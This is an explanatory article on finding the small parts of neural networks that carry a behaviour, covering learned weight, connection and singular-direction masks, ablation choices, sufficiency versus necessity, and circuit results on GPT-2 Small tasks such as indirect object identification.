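# Finding the small part of a neural network that carries a behaviour: learned masks, truncated SVD, random controls and ablation tests

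## What it means for a small part of a network to carry a behaviour

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, whose values come from training. Researchers often report that a small part of a trained network, such as a couple of dozen components or a few per cent of the weights, carries one behaviour, such as finishing a certain kind of sentence correctly. This can mean that the part is sufficient, so the behaviour survives when the rest of the network is removed, or that it is necessary, so the behaviour disappears when the part is removed. These claims need separate experiments, and a part can easily satisfy one and fail the other.

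### Inside a transformer

A network's weights are arranged in rectangular tables called matrices. A weight matrix W multiplies a list of numbers, or vector, x to produce another vector, Wx. The vectors that a network computes between input and output are its activations. Unlike the weights, the activations depend on the input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to these vectors, and much later work adopts its description. Each layer takes the vectors as input and adds its output back to them. The running total for each token is called its residual stream. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer has several attention heads,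 which work in parallel and copy information from one token's stream to another's. An MLP layer processes each token separately. One matrix maps the token's stream to a longer list of numbers, called neurons, a nonlinear function transforms each one, and a second matrix maps the result back. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector times its activation to the stream, as described in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

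A head has four weight matrices, which researchers usually multiply together in pairs. The QK matrix (query and key) determines which tokens the head attends to, and the OV matrix (output and value) determines what the head copies from them. Because the heads' outputs are added together, an experimenter can remove one head's output without changing those of the other heads in that layer. Later layers then compute on the altered residual stream.

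### The indirect object identification task

Many experiments on small parts of networks test GPT-2 Small on indirect object identification (IOI). OpenAI released GPT-2 Small in 2019, and it has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. The IOI task comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model receives an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", and has to predict the next word. The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

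Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. On 100,000 of them, GPT-2 Small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average, or odds of about 35 to 1. The figures vary with the prompts and the scoring method. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model. A cut-down model's score therefore means little without the full model's score on the same test.

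Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, some steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. The 26 heads make up 1.1 per cent of all pairs of a head and a token position. The claim that this small part carries the behaviour has an important qualification, since the experiments left every MLP layer in place.

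### Weights or directions

A part of a network can be a set of attention heads, as it is here, but each head contains many weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argue for searching among individual weights. Two functions can pass through the same neurons but compute with different weights, in which case the neurons do little more than carry signals for both. An analysis that groups neurons will miss this separation.

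The alternative is to search among directions. Elhage and colleagues note that the residual stream has no privileged basis: if one rotated all its vectors and rotated the surrounding matrices to match, the model would behave exactly as before. So there is no reason to expect any individual number in the stream to stand for anything. Information sits in subspaces, each consisting of all the combinations of some set of directions. A single head operates on a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions. Even a head may be too coarse a unit, because Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) report in *Beyond Components* that heads that earlier work treated as having one function contain several overlapping functions along different directions.

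Neurons are a special case because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result. Researchers now seem to have been too hasty in largely giving up on neurons as units of explanation because a single neuron often responds to unrelated inputs. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as the features learned by sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined what neurons add to the output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 per cent of sampled cases.

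### Masks and singular directions

A mask is a list of numbers, one for each weight, connection or direction, in which 1 keeps the item and 0 removes it. A learned mask is one that gradient descent finds while the network's own weights stay frozen. The items a mask keeps form a subnetwork, and the rest form the complement. A circuit is a subnetwork proposed as the explanation of one behaviour and described as a graph of components and connections.

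Density is the share of candidates that the mask keeps, and sparsity is one minus density. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a set of 1,158 connections in GPT-2 Small that performs IOI with a density of 3.56 per cent, which implies about 32,500 candidate connections. This percentage and the 1.1 per cent of Wang and colleagues have different denominators, so they don't mean that one part is three times the size of the other.

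A mask over directions needs a list of directions first, and the usual way to get one is singular value decomposition (SVD). Any real matrix W is a sum of simple terms:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term is a singular direction. It measures how far the input points along the unit vector vᵢ, multiplies that amount by the strength σᵢ (the singular value, which is never negative), and outputs the result along the unit vector uᵢ. The vᵢ are at right angles to one another, and so are the uᵢ. By convention, the strongest term comes first.

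Take the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). Its singular values are √45, about 6.71, and √5, about 2.24. The first input direction is (1, 1)/√2 and the first output direction (1, 3)/√10. For the second term they are (1, −1)/√2 and (3, −1)/√10. Multiplied out, the two terms are:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| First term (strength 6.71) | 1.5, 1.5 | 4.5, 4.5 |
| Second term (strength 2.24) | 1.5, −1.5 | −0.5, 0.5 |
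| Sum, W | 3, 0 | 4, 5 |

A mask of (1, 0) keeps the first term and drops the second. Here that is the same as truncated SVD, which keeps the k strongest singular directions because they give the closest approximation to the whole matrix. For the input (1, −1), the full matrix gives (3, −1), but the truncated one gives (0, 0), because this input lies entirely along the weaker direction. If the behaviour used inputs like that one, the stronger term would be useless for it, and a mask fitted to the behaviour would keep the weaker term.

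In a real model the lists are longer. A head's OV matrix in GPT-2 Small is 768 by 768, but the head passes information through only 64 dimensions, so at most 64 of the matrix's singular directions have nonzero singular values.

### Sufficient and necessary

Let f be the full network, S a part of it, and B a score for the behaviour on a fixed set of inputs. Then f(S) is the network with only S running, and f(not S) is the network with only S removed.

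- S is sufficient if B is about as high for f(S) as for f.
- S is necessary if B collapses for f(not S).

Removing S is the same as running the rest of the network without it. So, leaving aside cases where the score falls only part of the way, S is unnecessary exactly when the rest of the network is sufficient. Showing that S works alone doesn't show whether the rest would also work alone.

A toy network makes this concrete. The input x is 0 or 1, and the network should repeat it. Two hidden units, a and b, each copy x. The output is 1 if a + b exceeds a threshold, and 0 otherwise. With the threshold at 0.5, the units are two redundant copies of one function. With the threshold at 1.5, the network needs both. When x is 0 the output is 0 in every case, so only x = 1 is a real test:

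| What runs, with x = 1 | a + b | Output, threshold 0.5 | Output, threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both units | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| only a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| only b | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the redundant network, a and b are each sufficient. Neither is necessary, because the network needs only one of them. With a higher threshold, each unit is necessary and neither is sufficient. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the same two cases, as an OR gate and an AND gate, to warn against inferring one property from the other.

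GPT-2 Small has this kind of redundancy. Wang and colleagues found "backup name mover" heads, which do not normally copy the name to the output but start doing so when the regular name movers are removed. The MLP layers are similarly redundant on a larger scale. The model still did well at IOI after losing any one MLP layer other than the first, but could not do the task at all after losing all the later ones. Testing those layers one at a time might therefore have suggested that none of them mattered.

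Sufficiency also has a weaker form, which is easy to confuse with the one above. In activation patching, an experimenter saves an activation from a run on one input and inserts it into a run on another. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the score of "Prize". Inserting the neuron's saved activation into a run on random words is enough to restore the answer. But that activation already includes the effect of the head's copying, and if the neuron ran without the head, it would have nothing to combine. In the idealised model of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026), different quantities determine the effects of patching and removal, so patching any one of several redundant components can flip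 a decision while removing any one of them does not.

### What takes the removed part's place

When an experimenter removes, or ablates, part of a network, later layers still need an input in its place. The experimenter has to choose that input, usually from three options.

Zero ablation sets the part's contribution to 0, which is simple but arbitrary. Later layers may rely on an activation's average value as a constant, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. Chen and colleagues still use zeros because they want parts that can work with everything else switched off. They call such a part a sheaf.

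Mean ablation replaces the part's activation with its average over a set of inputs. This removes information that varies across the set but keeps information that is constant. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain the information that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, using the same template to preserve the grammar.

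The last choice is to replace the part's activation with its activation on a corrupted version of the input. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this, partly because it tends to keep activations closer to ones the model normally produces. But it removes only what differs between the two inputs, so if the corrupted sentence has new names in the same pattern, it doesn't disturb whatever handles the pattern. In the toy network, with both inputs equally common, the three replacements for unit a when x = 1 are 0, 0.5 and, with x = 0 as the corrupted input, 0 again. The choice of replacement can change whether we conclude that a part carries the behaviour.

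After the replacement comes the comparison with the full model. Accuracy is one yardstick. A finer one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' output probabilities, p for the full model and q for the cut-down one:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The sum runs over all possible next tokens y. The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Suppose only two names are possible, and the full model gives "Mary" 0.9 and "John" 0.1, while the cut-down model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.23. Both models still prefer "Mary", so accuracy does not change. The divergence also depends on the order of the distributions, and swapping p and q here gives about 0.31.

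### Why the difference matters

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that when ablating a circuit changes a behaviour, this shows the ablation's effect on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour has a unique location. This limits what interpretability researchers can conclude from an explanation. It matters more for editing, because deleting a sufficient part accomplishes little if a second copy remains. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons. In their companion piece, they report that most of the "unlearning" methods they tested, which are meant to delete hazardous knowledge, appear to hide it instead.

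Compression requires only that the part kept be sufficient, but it must be sufficient for everything the model does, and it must be the same part for every input. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many MLP neurons a model must keep on each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9 per cent. The share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models to 21.5 per cent in the largest, while the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These neurons are chosen separately for each token, so the largest model's 21.5 per cent is not a fixed set that an engineer could keep while deleting the rest.

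## Learning a mask over weights and connections

GPT-2 Small has about 32,500 candidate connections, which allow 2³²⁵⁰⁰ different masks, far too many to try. Testing connections one at a time misses combined effects, as with the MLP layers that look dispensable until several are removed together. Gradient descent can adjust every entry of a mask at once, but it relies on how the loss (the error that training is meant to reduce) changes when an entry changes slightly, and an entry that can only be 0 or 1 cannot change slightly. Mask-learning methods differ mainly in how they handle this problem.

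### From logits to a binary mask

Csordás and colleagues take a trained network, freeze its weights and choose a target task, usually a subset of its training examples. Each weight w gets one adjustable number, a logit l. The sigmoid of the logit, σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), is the probability of keeping that weight. All the probabilities start at 0.9 (a logit of about 2.20), so mask training begins with most of the network in place.

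Every training step draws a random mask. For each weight, the program draws two numbers, U₁ and U₂, uniformly between 0 and 1, and computes

s = σ((l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)) / τ)

This is the Gumbel-sigmoid. It subtracts random noise from the logit and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The temperature τ controls how close to the ends of that range the values fall. The next step rounds s:

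b = [1(s > 0.5) − s]stop + s

Here 1(s > 0.5) equals 1 if s exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. In the forward pass the two copies of s cancel, so b is exactly 0 or 1. In the backward pass, "stop" makes the software treat the bracket as a constant, so b has the same slope as s. This method is called a straight-through estimator.

The network then runs with w·b in place of w. The probability that b is 1 is exactly σ(l) at any temperature τ, and Csordás and colleagues set τ to 1. A single random mask gives a noisy gradient, so they split each batch of examples into several parts, typically four to eight, and draw a separate mask for each.

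The loss is the error on the target task plus a sparsity penalty, which is α times the sum of all the logits. After training, the final mask is deterministic and keeps every weight whose σ(l) is above 0.5. Most of the probabilities end up near 0 or 1, so few weights are close to this threshold.

Mask entries are rounded to 0 or 1 so that the mask can only delete a weight or keep it unchanged. If entries could take any value, training could scale each weight up or down, and the rescaled network may compute a different function from the original.

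Csordás and colleagues trained a five-layer network to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input that selected the operation. With the addition mask applied, the network kept 100 per cent accuracy on addition but fell to 0 on multiplication. It tended to add even when the input selected multiplication. The multiplication mask kept about 3.8 times as many weights as the addition mask.

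### One weight in one training step

A toy network outputs b·w·x, with w = 0.5 and x = 2, and the correct output is 1.2. The loss is half the squared error, the penalty strength α is 0.01, and each step moves the logit by the full slope (a learning rate of 1). The table shows one draw that keeps the weight and one that drops it, both starting from a logit of 2.197.

| | Draw that keeps the weight | Draw that drops it |
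|---|---|---|
| U₁ and U₂ | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.05 and 0.9 |
| Noise subtracted from the logit | 0.857 | 3.348 |
| s | 0.792 | 0.240 |
| b | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 1 | 0 |
| Loss | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| Slope of the loss in b | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Slope of s in the logit, s(1 − s) | 0.164 | 0.183 |
| Slope of the loss in the logit | −0.033 | −0.219 |
| The same with the penalty added | −0.023 | −0.209 |
| New logit | 2.220 | 2.406 |
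| New probability of keeping the weight | 0.902 | 0.917 |

Both draws raise the logit because the weight helps. If the weight had made no difference to the output, only the penalty would have changed the logit, lowering it by 0.01 per step. After 220 steps the logit would have fallen below zero, and the final mask would have dropped the weight. In effect, α sets how much a weight must help to be kept.

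The straight-through slope is an approximation. In this example, the exact slope of the average loss is 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.02 − 0.72), or −0.063. The straight-through estimate, averaged over all possible draws, is about −0.040, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, rejected the estimator because of this bias. Csordás and colleagues reply that the errors don't build up from layer to layer, because each path from the loss back to a logit passes through only one rounding step.

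### Hard-concrete gates and ranked scores

Louizos and colleagues wanted to penalise the L₀ norm, which is the number of nonzero weights. Unlike penalties on the size of the weights, it doesn't shrink the ones that remain. Their solution was the hard-concrete gate. It draws one uniform number u, computes a value between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly at both ends and clips whatever sticks out:

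s = σ((l + log u − log(1 − u)) / β)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

With l = 0 and β = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.6 gives a gate of about 0.73, while u = 0.8 gives a stretched value of 1.03, which is clipped to 1. The probability that the gate is nonzero is σ(l + β log 11), or about 0.77 here. The penalty is the sum of these probabilities, which equals the expected number of nonzero gates, and gradient descent can reduce it directly.

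The method doesn't round the gates during training, so it doesn't need a straight-through estimator. But about half the draws in this example leave the gate partly open, which causes the rescaling that Csordás and colleagues set out to prevent. Rescaling didn't matter for the method's original purpose, which was to train the weights and gates together to get a smaller network. It is a problem when studying what an existing network computes, so interpretability researchers who use hard-concrete masks round the gates at the end of training and test the rounded version.

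Another approach gives each weight or connection a score, keeps the k highest-scoring ones in each forward pass, and updates the scores with a straight-through estimator. This lets the researcher choose the size of the part directly instead of relying on a penalty to produce it. Movement pruning works this way, although its original form also fine-tunes the weights. *CircuitTree* (2026) lists it alongside hard-concrete masks as a standard way to find sparse sets of weights.

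Masks can also be learned without randomness. Jia and Rinard (2023), in *Effective Neural Network L₀ Regularization With BinMask*, keep an item whenever its score is at least zero. They argue that random masks force a choice between slow training and noisy gradients, and that a network trained under changing masks may need further tuning once the mask is fixed. To select exactly k input features, they average each mask entry over recent steps and search for a penalty at which a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.8 keeps k features. This range prevents the cut-off from splitting a group of features whose averages are all near 0 or all near 1. Their method performed competitively on several benchmarks, but they trained the networks' weights together with the masks, so the result is only indirect evidence about masks on frozen networks.

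### Masks on connections

A mask that deletes most of the weights can still leave almost every component connected to every other, which makes a poor circuit diagram. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, therefore put hard-concrete masks on the connections, or edges, between components. Component i normally reads the sum of the outputs y of all earlier components j. In Edge Pruning it reads

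Σ [zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ]

where ỹⱼ is component j's output on a corrupted version of the prompt. An entry of 1 passes the real output and an entry of 0 replaces it with the corrupted one. An entry of 0.25 mixes them one to three. Since each component now reads a different mixture, the program can't keep a single running total in the residual stream. It has to store all the earlier outputs separately, at a considerable cost in memory.

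Training minimises the KL divergence from the full model. Bhaskar and colleagues use a target sparsity t instead of a fixed penalty. They add the term λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where s is now the current sparsity, and adjust λ₁ and λ₂ during training to keep pushing s towards t. For GPT-2 Small, the target rises from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. High sparsity was hard to reach with masks on connections alone, so a second set of masks can switch off whole components. After training, a search finds the rounding threshold at which the share of entries rounded to 1 equals the average mask value. This threshold usually falls between 0.2 and 0.8.

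The main baselines were ACDC, a 2023 method that tests connections one at a time, and edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection. With 200 IOI examples and 96.6 per cent of the connections removed, Edge Pruning reached a KL divergence of 0.25, against 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for attribution patching. Choosing between the two names at random would give 0.69. Attribution patching took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours.

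Bhaskar and colleagues tested Edge Pruning on two tiny transformers that they had compiled from known programs, so the right circuit was known in advance. It recovered both circuits exactly, which is better evidence that the masks find real structure. They also applied it to CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times larger than GPT-2 Small, on evaluating expressions such as "(True and False) or True". A circuit of 1,041 connections out of 3.87 million was right 79.25 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the full model. But the two gave the same answer on only 90 per cent of the test examples, so their behaviour differed more than their accuracy did. The run took about 35 hours on 32 high-end GPUs.

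Later work speeds up the search by starting with a better mask. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, set the initial mask from attribution scores and then ran Edge Pruning for 1,000 steps. On a benchmark with two models and two tasks, this improved the average circuit performance score from 1.59 with attribution scores alone to 1.75. The circuits' average mismatch with the full model rose slightly, from 0.03 to 0.04.

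### Pruning weights and connections together

*Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of mask in a method called DiscoGP. It uses the Gumbel-sigmoid and straight-through formulas above, with one logit per weight and one per connection. The main loss term is the negative log-probability that the cut-down model assigns to the full model's answer. The sparsity penalty is the average of σ(l) over the weights plus the average over the connections, and another term penalises masks whose complement can still do the task. After training, DiscoGP deletes any component that no longer has a path to both the input and the output.

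Yu and colleagues compared the versions on IOI in GPT-2 Small, setting removed parts to zero:

| Method | Weights kept | Connections kept | KL divergence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight masks only | 1.87% | 100% | 0.0438 | 98.4% |
| Connection masks only | 100% | 2.97% | 0.0322 | 100% |
| Both (DiscoGP) | 1.79% | 2.03% | 0.0204 | 100% |

Masking weights alone removed 98 per cent of the weights, but 93.6 per cent of the components still had some weights left. Masking weights and connections jointly left only 17.3 per cent of the components. Joint masking also gave the lowest KL divergence of the three versions, though all three did the task nearly perfectly. Pruning jointly mostly reduces the number of connections, since the share of weights removed barely changes.

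These divergences aren't comparable with Edge Pruning's much higher 0.25. Yu and colleagues computed theirs over only the possible answers, because they argued that a circuit for one task shouldn't have to match the model on anything else. Bhaskar and colleagues used the whole vocabulary, and they replaced removed connections with corrupted activations instead of zeros. ACDC finds its circuit by patching in activations from other inputs, and that circuit scored only 51.6 per cent, about the same as guessing, when Yu and colleagues tested it with zeros.

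Chen and colleagues use DiscoGP's connection masks without its weight masks, because a graph is easier to analyse theoretically. Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, extended DiscoGP to two speech models, HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. Memory use was a problem, because the number of connection masks grows with the square of the total number of attention heads. Cutting some of the residual connections slows this growth. One version with such cuts classified vowels from Wav2Vec 2.0 with 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 85.6 per cent for the original method, but a more drastic cut reduced accuracy to 53.9 per cent. *CircuitTree*, from October 2026, trains DiscoGP circuits for binary decisions about speech sounds and combines them into a classifier for whole syllables.

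### Circuits in weight-sparse transformers

All these methods look for a small part in a network that wasn't designed to have one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI changed the network instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

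Gao and colleagues apply their masks to nodes: single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and the individual numbers that each layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each node has one parameter between −1 and 1, and a step function keeps the node if the parameter is positive. The backward pass uses the slope of a sigmoid in place of the step's slope. Removed nodes are set to their average activation over the training data. Training minimises the task loss plus a small penalty for every node kept. A search then finds the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. Finally, the procedure rescales and shifts the circuit's output logits, because the pruned models are often badly calibrated. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether this step is principled.

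At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with a similar loss on predicting Python code in general. An edge is a nonzero weight between two kept nodes. Nearly every possible edge exists in a dense model, so a circuit with the same number of nodes would have many more edges there. The factor of 16 therefore doesn't mean that the dense model uses 16 times as many neurons.

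The sparse circuits are small enough to read. The one for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability, and the result is only weak evidence of how compact the circuits are in the dense models that people actually use.

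### Penalties, seeds and small prompt sets

The size of a learned part depends on how strongly training penalises the mask for keeping weights or connections. Csordás and colleagues warn that too weak a penalty leaves in weights that the task doesn't need, so that two functions seem to share more of the network than they do, while too strong a penalty removes weights that the task does need. They recommend training a mask on everything the network does, raising the penalty strength, α, until performance starts to drop, and then lowering it until performance is adequate, for example above 95 per cent of the original. They found that the exact value of α mattered little and that the same value also worked for networks of other sizes.

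Others have had more trouble choosing settings. Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to apply too much or too little pressure when pruning one of their tiny compiled models, and solved the problem by training for 6,000 steps. Mondorf and colleagues found different best settings for different models and tasks. Gao and colleagues retuned their settings for every combination of model and task, using 256 pruning runs each time. They report that the first results were generally poor and the last ones dramatically better. A circuit may therefore be large only because the search was badly tuned.

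Redundancy can also cause the final threshold to remove weights that the network needs. In a network that follows simple written commands, Csordás and colleagues found many interchangeable sets of weights leading out of the word embeddings (the vectors that represent the input words). The random masks worked during training because they usually included some of these sets. But no single set was likely to be included, so the threshold removed all of them, and with them the entire layer. Csordás and colleagues had to make the embeddings smaller to avoid this.

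The learned mask also depends on the random seed, which determines the starting values and the random draws. Csordás and colleagues trained pairs of masks on the same image-recognition tasks and found an average overlap of 93 per cent, measured as the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in either. But runs with similar scores can also find different connections. When Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds on language tasks, the circuits had very similar sizes and KL divergences, but their overlap was typically only 50 to 70 per cent. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share between two thirds and about four fifths of their connections.

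A weight mask for GPT-2 Small has tens of millions of adjustable entries but is typically trained on a few hundred examples, so it could fit accidental features of those examples. Earlier studies often tested a circuit on the same prompts used to find it, but Bhaskar and colleagues found their IOI circuits with 200 training and 200 validation examples and tested them on 36,084 others. Increasing the training set to 100,000 examples lowered the KL divergence only from 0.25 to 0.20, which suggests that overfitting was mild, at least for masks on connections. However, all these prompts come from the same 30 templates, so the test doesn't show whether the circuits work on sentences of another form.

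More prompts don't help if the task is poorly defined. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual procedure returns one circuit per dataset and so assumes the model has one mechanism for the whole dataset. If the model has two, a single mask will mix them.

### Whether training a mask is itself learning

Deleting weights changes what a network computes, so choosing which ones to delete is a way of programming it. A successful mask might therefore show what the network can be made to do by deleting weights, rather than what it was already doing. For example, researchers have obtained useful behaviour by training masks on networks with random weights.

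Csordás and colleagues tested whether a mask had created a new computation by applying the trained mask to only half of a network's layers. If it had, the masked half should pass on signals that the unmasked half couldn't use. In nearly every case, performance fell only slightly. The exception was a very large network that had to do two additions, with the mask on its early layers. A smaller version of the same network didn't have this problem. They also argue that their choice of task makes a new computation less likely, because the network has already learned to handle the examples used to train the mask, so the easiest way to do well is to select an existing computation.

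This protection is weaker when the task is new to the network. Wei and colleagues studied speech models trained on unlabelled recordings. A classifier trained on top of the unmodified Wav2Vec 2.0 identified 55.3 per cent of vowels correctly. A DiscoGP mask that kept 3.1 per cent of the weights and 0.6 per cent of the connections raised accuracy to 85.6 per cent, compared with the 77.8 per cent they got by fine-tuning the model's top two layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that deletion removes noise, but also that mask training lets the model adapt somewhat, much as fine-tuning does.

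One control by Wei and colleagues suggests that adaptation is a large part of the explanation. They replaced the trained classifier with a fixed random one and trained only the mask, and accuracy was still 85.3 per cent. A random classifier assigns its 15 vowel labels arbitrarily, so the unmasked model's output can't have been arranged to suit those assignments in advance, and the mask must have altered it to fit them. Wei and colleagues instead take the result as evidence that the relevant computation is in the speech model and not in the classifier.

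The danger is smaller for IOI, which GPT-2 Small already does well. It is smaller still when the loss rewards agreement with the full model, as in Edge Pruning and DiscoGP, because outperforming the original then doesn't lower the loss. Even so, Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the full model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

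## Learning a mask over singular directions

A mask over whole attention heads is too coarse if each head does several jobs. A mask over single weights is hard to interpret because, as with the residual stream, one can rotate a head's 64 internal dimensions and change nearly every number in its value and output matrices without changing what the head does. The rotation doesn't change the product of the two matrices, so the product's singular directions stay the same. GPT-2 Small also has only about 37,000 directions with nonzero singular values, compared with tens of millions of weights.

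Ahmad and colleagues freeze the network's weights, split each matrix into its singular directions and learn a mask entry between 0 and 1 for each direction.

### Folding the biases into the matrices

Most layers of GPT-2 compute Wx + b, where b is a fixed vector called the bias. Decomposing W alone would miss the bias, so the method puts b in front of W as an extra column and a 1 in front of the input. For the function 3 + 2x, the augmented matrix is (3, 2) and the augmented input is (1, x).

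An attention head computes a query for one token and a key for another, each with its own bias, and the attention score is their dot product. Expanding the product gives one term that depends on both tokens, two that depend on one token each, and a constant. A single augmented QK matrix of 769 by 769 produces all four terms. It still has at most 64 nonzero singular values, because queries and keys have only 64 dimensions.

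The augmented OV matrix has 65 directions. The extra one comes from the output bias, which the 12 heads of a layer share and which Ahmad and colleagues divide equally among them. An MLP layer has a nonlinear function between its two matrices, so one can't multiply them together. Each gets its own decomposition, with up to 769 directions for the first matrix and 768 for the second. With 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, the whole model has 144 × (64 + 65) + 12 × (769 + 768), or 37,020, mask entries.

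### What happens to a removed direction

In the OV and MLP matrices, a removed direction gets its input from a corrupted prompt, much as a removed connection does in Edge Pruning. The output of a masked matrix is

Σ σₖuₖ [mₖ(vₖ·x) + (1 − mₖ)(vₖ·x̃)]

where x is the input in the current run and x̃ is the input at the same place in the corrupted run. The corrupted prompt differs slightly from the original and has a different right answer.

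The earlier matrix, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), has two terms with strengths of 6.71 and 2.24. The full matrix gives (6, 8) for the input (2, 0) and (0, 10) for the corrupted input (0, 2). The table compares this kind of removal with setting the removed term to zero.

| Mask | Removed term gets the corrupted input | Removed term set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), keeps both terms | 6, 8 | 6, 8 |
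| (0, 1), keeps the weaker term | 6, 8 | 3, −1 |
| (1, 0), keeps the stronger term | 0, 10 | 3, 9 |

The two inputs have the same component along the stronger direction and differ only along the weaker one. The stronger term supplies most of the output, but the method can remove it without changing the output because the corrupted run supplies the same contribution. So a direction with a mask entry of 0 doesn't help distinguish the two prompts, but it may still contribute to the output.

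In the QK matrices, by contrast, a direction that the mask removes contributes zero to the attention score, and no corrupted input replaces it. Ahmad and colleagues argue that a head has only one set of attention scores, and that adding scores from a second prompt would mix incompatible measures of similarity. The corrupted prompt usually has the same sentence structure, so its scores may resemble the original ones, and training would then push the mask entry towards 0 even for a useful direction. But this also happens in the OV and MLP matrices, as the example shows. A low mask entry therefore means different things in different matrices. The mask can remove an OV direction that does the same thing on every prompt, but it may have to keep a QK direction that does so.

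### The loss

Training minimises

KL(p‖q) + λ Σ mₖ

The first term is the KL divergence from the full model. The second is the L1 norm of the mask, which equals the sum of its entries because none is negative. With λ set to 0.00015, a fully open direction must lower the KL divergence by more than 0.00015 to be worth keeping. The loss is deterministic and requires neither a straight-through estimator nor hard-concrete gates. However, the penalty also shrinks the entries of directions that the task depends on, and it doesn't force entries to either end of their range.

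### Three tasks in GPT-2 Small

Ahmad and colleagues tested the method on IOI, Greater-Than and Gender Pronoun. In Greater-Than, the model should complete a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13" with digits that make a later year, such as "28". In Gender Pronoun, it should complete "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he", and the matching sentence about Mary with "she". The researchers trained each mask on 1,000 or 2,000 prompts and stopped when the loss on held-out prompts levelled off. They then tested the masks on separate sets of 1,000 prompts for IOI, 2,000 for Greater-Than and 307 for Gender Pronoun.

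| Task | Directions pruned | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, full model | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Greater-Than | 95.2% | 0.23 | not reported | not reported | 0.33 |
| Gender Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

These percentages leave out directions whose singular value is zero. They imply that the masks kept about 3,200 directions for IOI, 1,800 for Greater-Than and 1,200 for Gender Pronoun. Ahmad and colleagues also report a much lower KL divergence for the learned directions than for the strongest directions or random ones.

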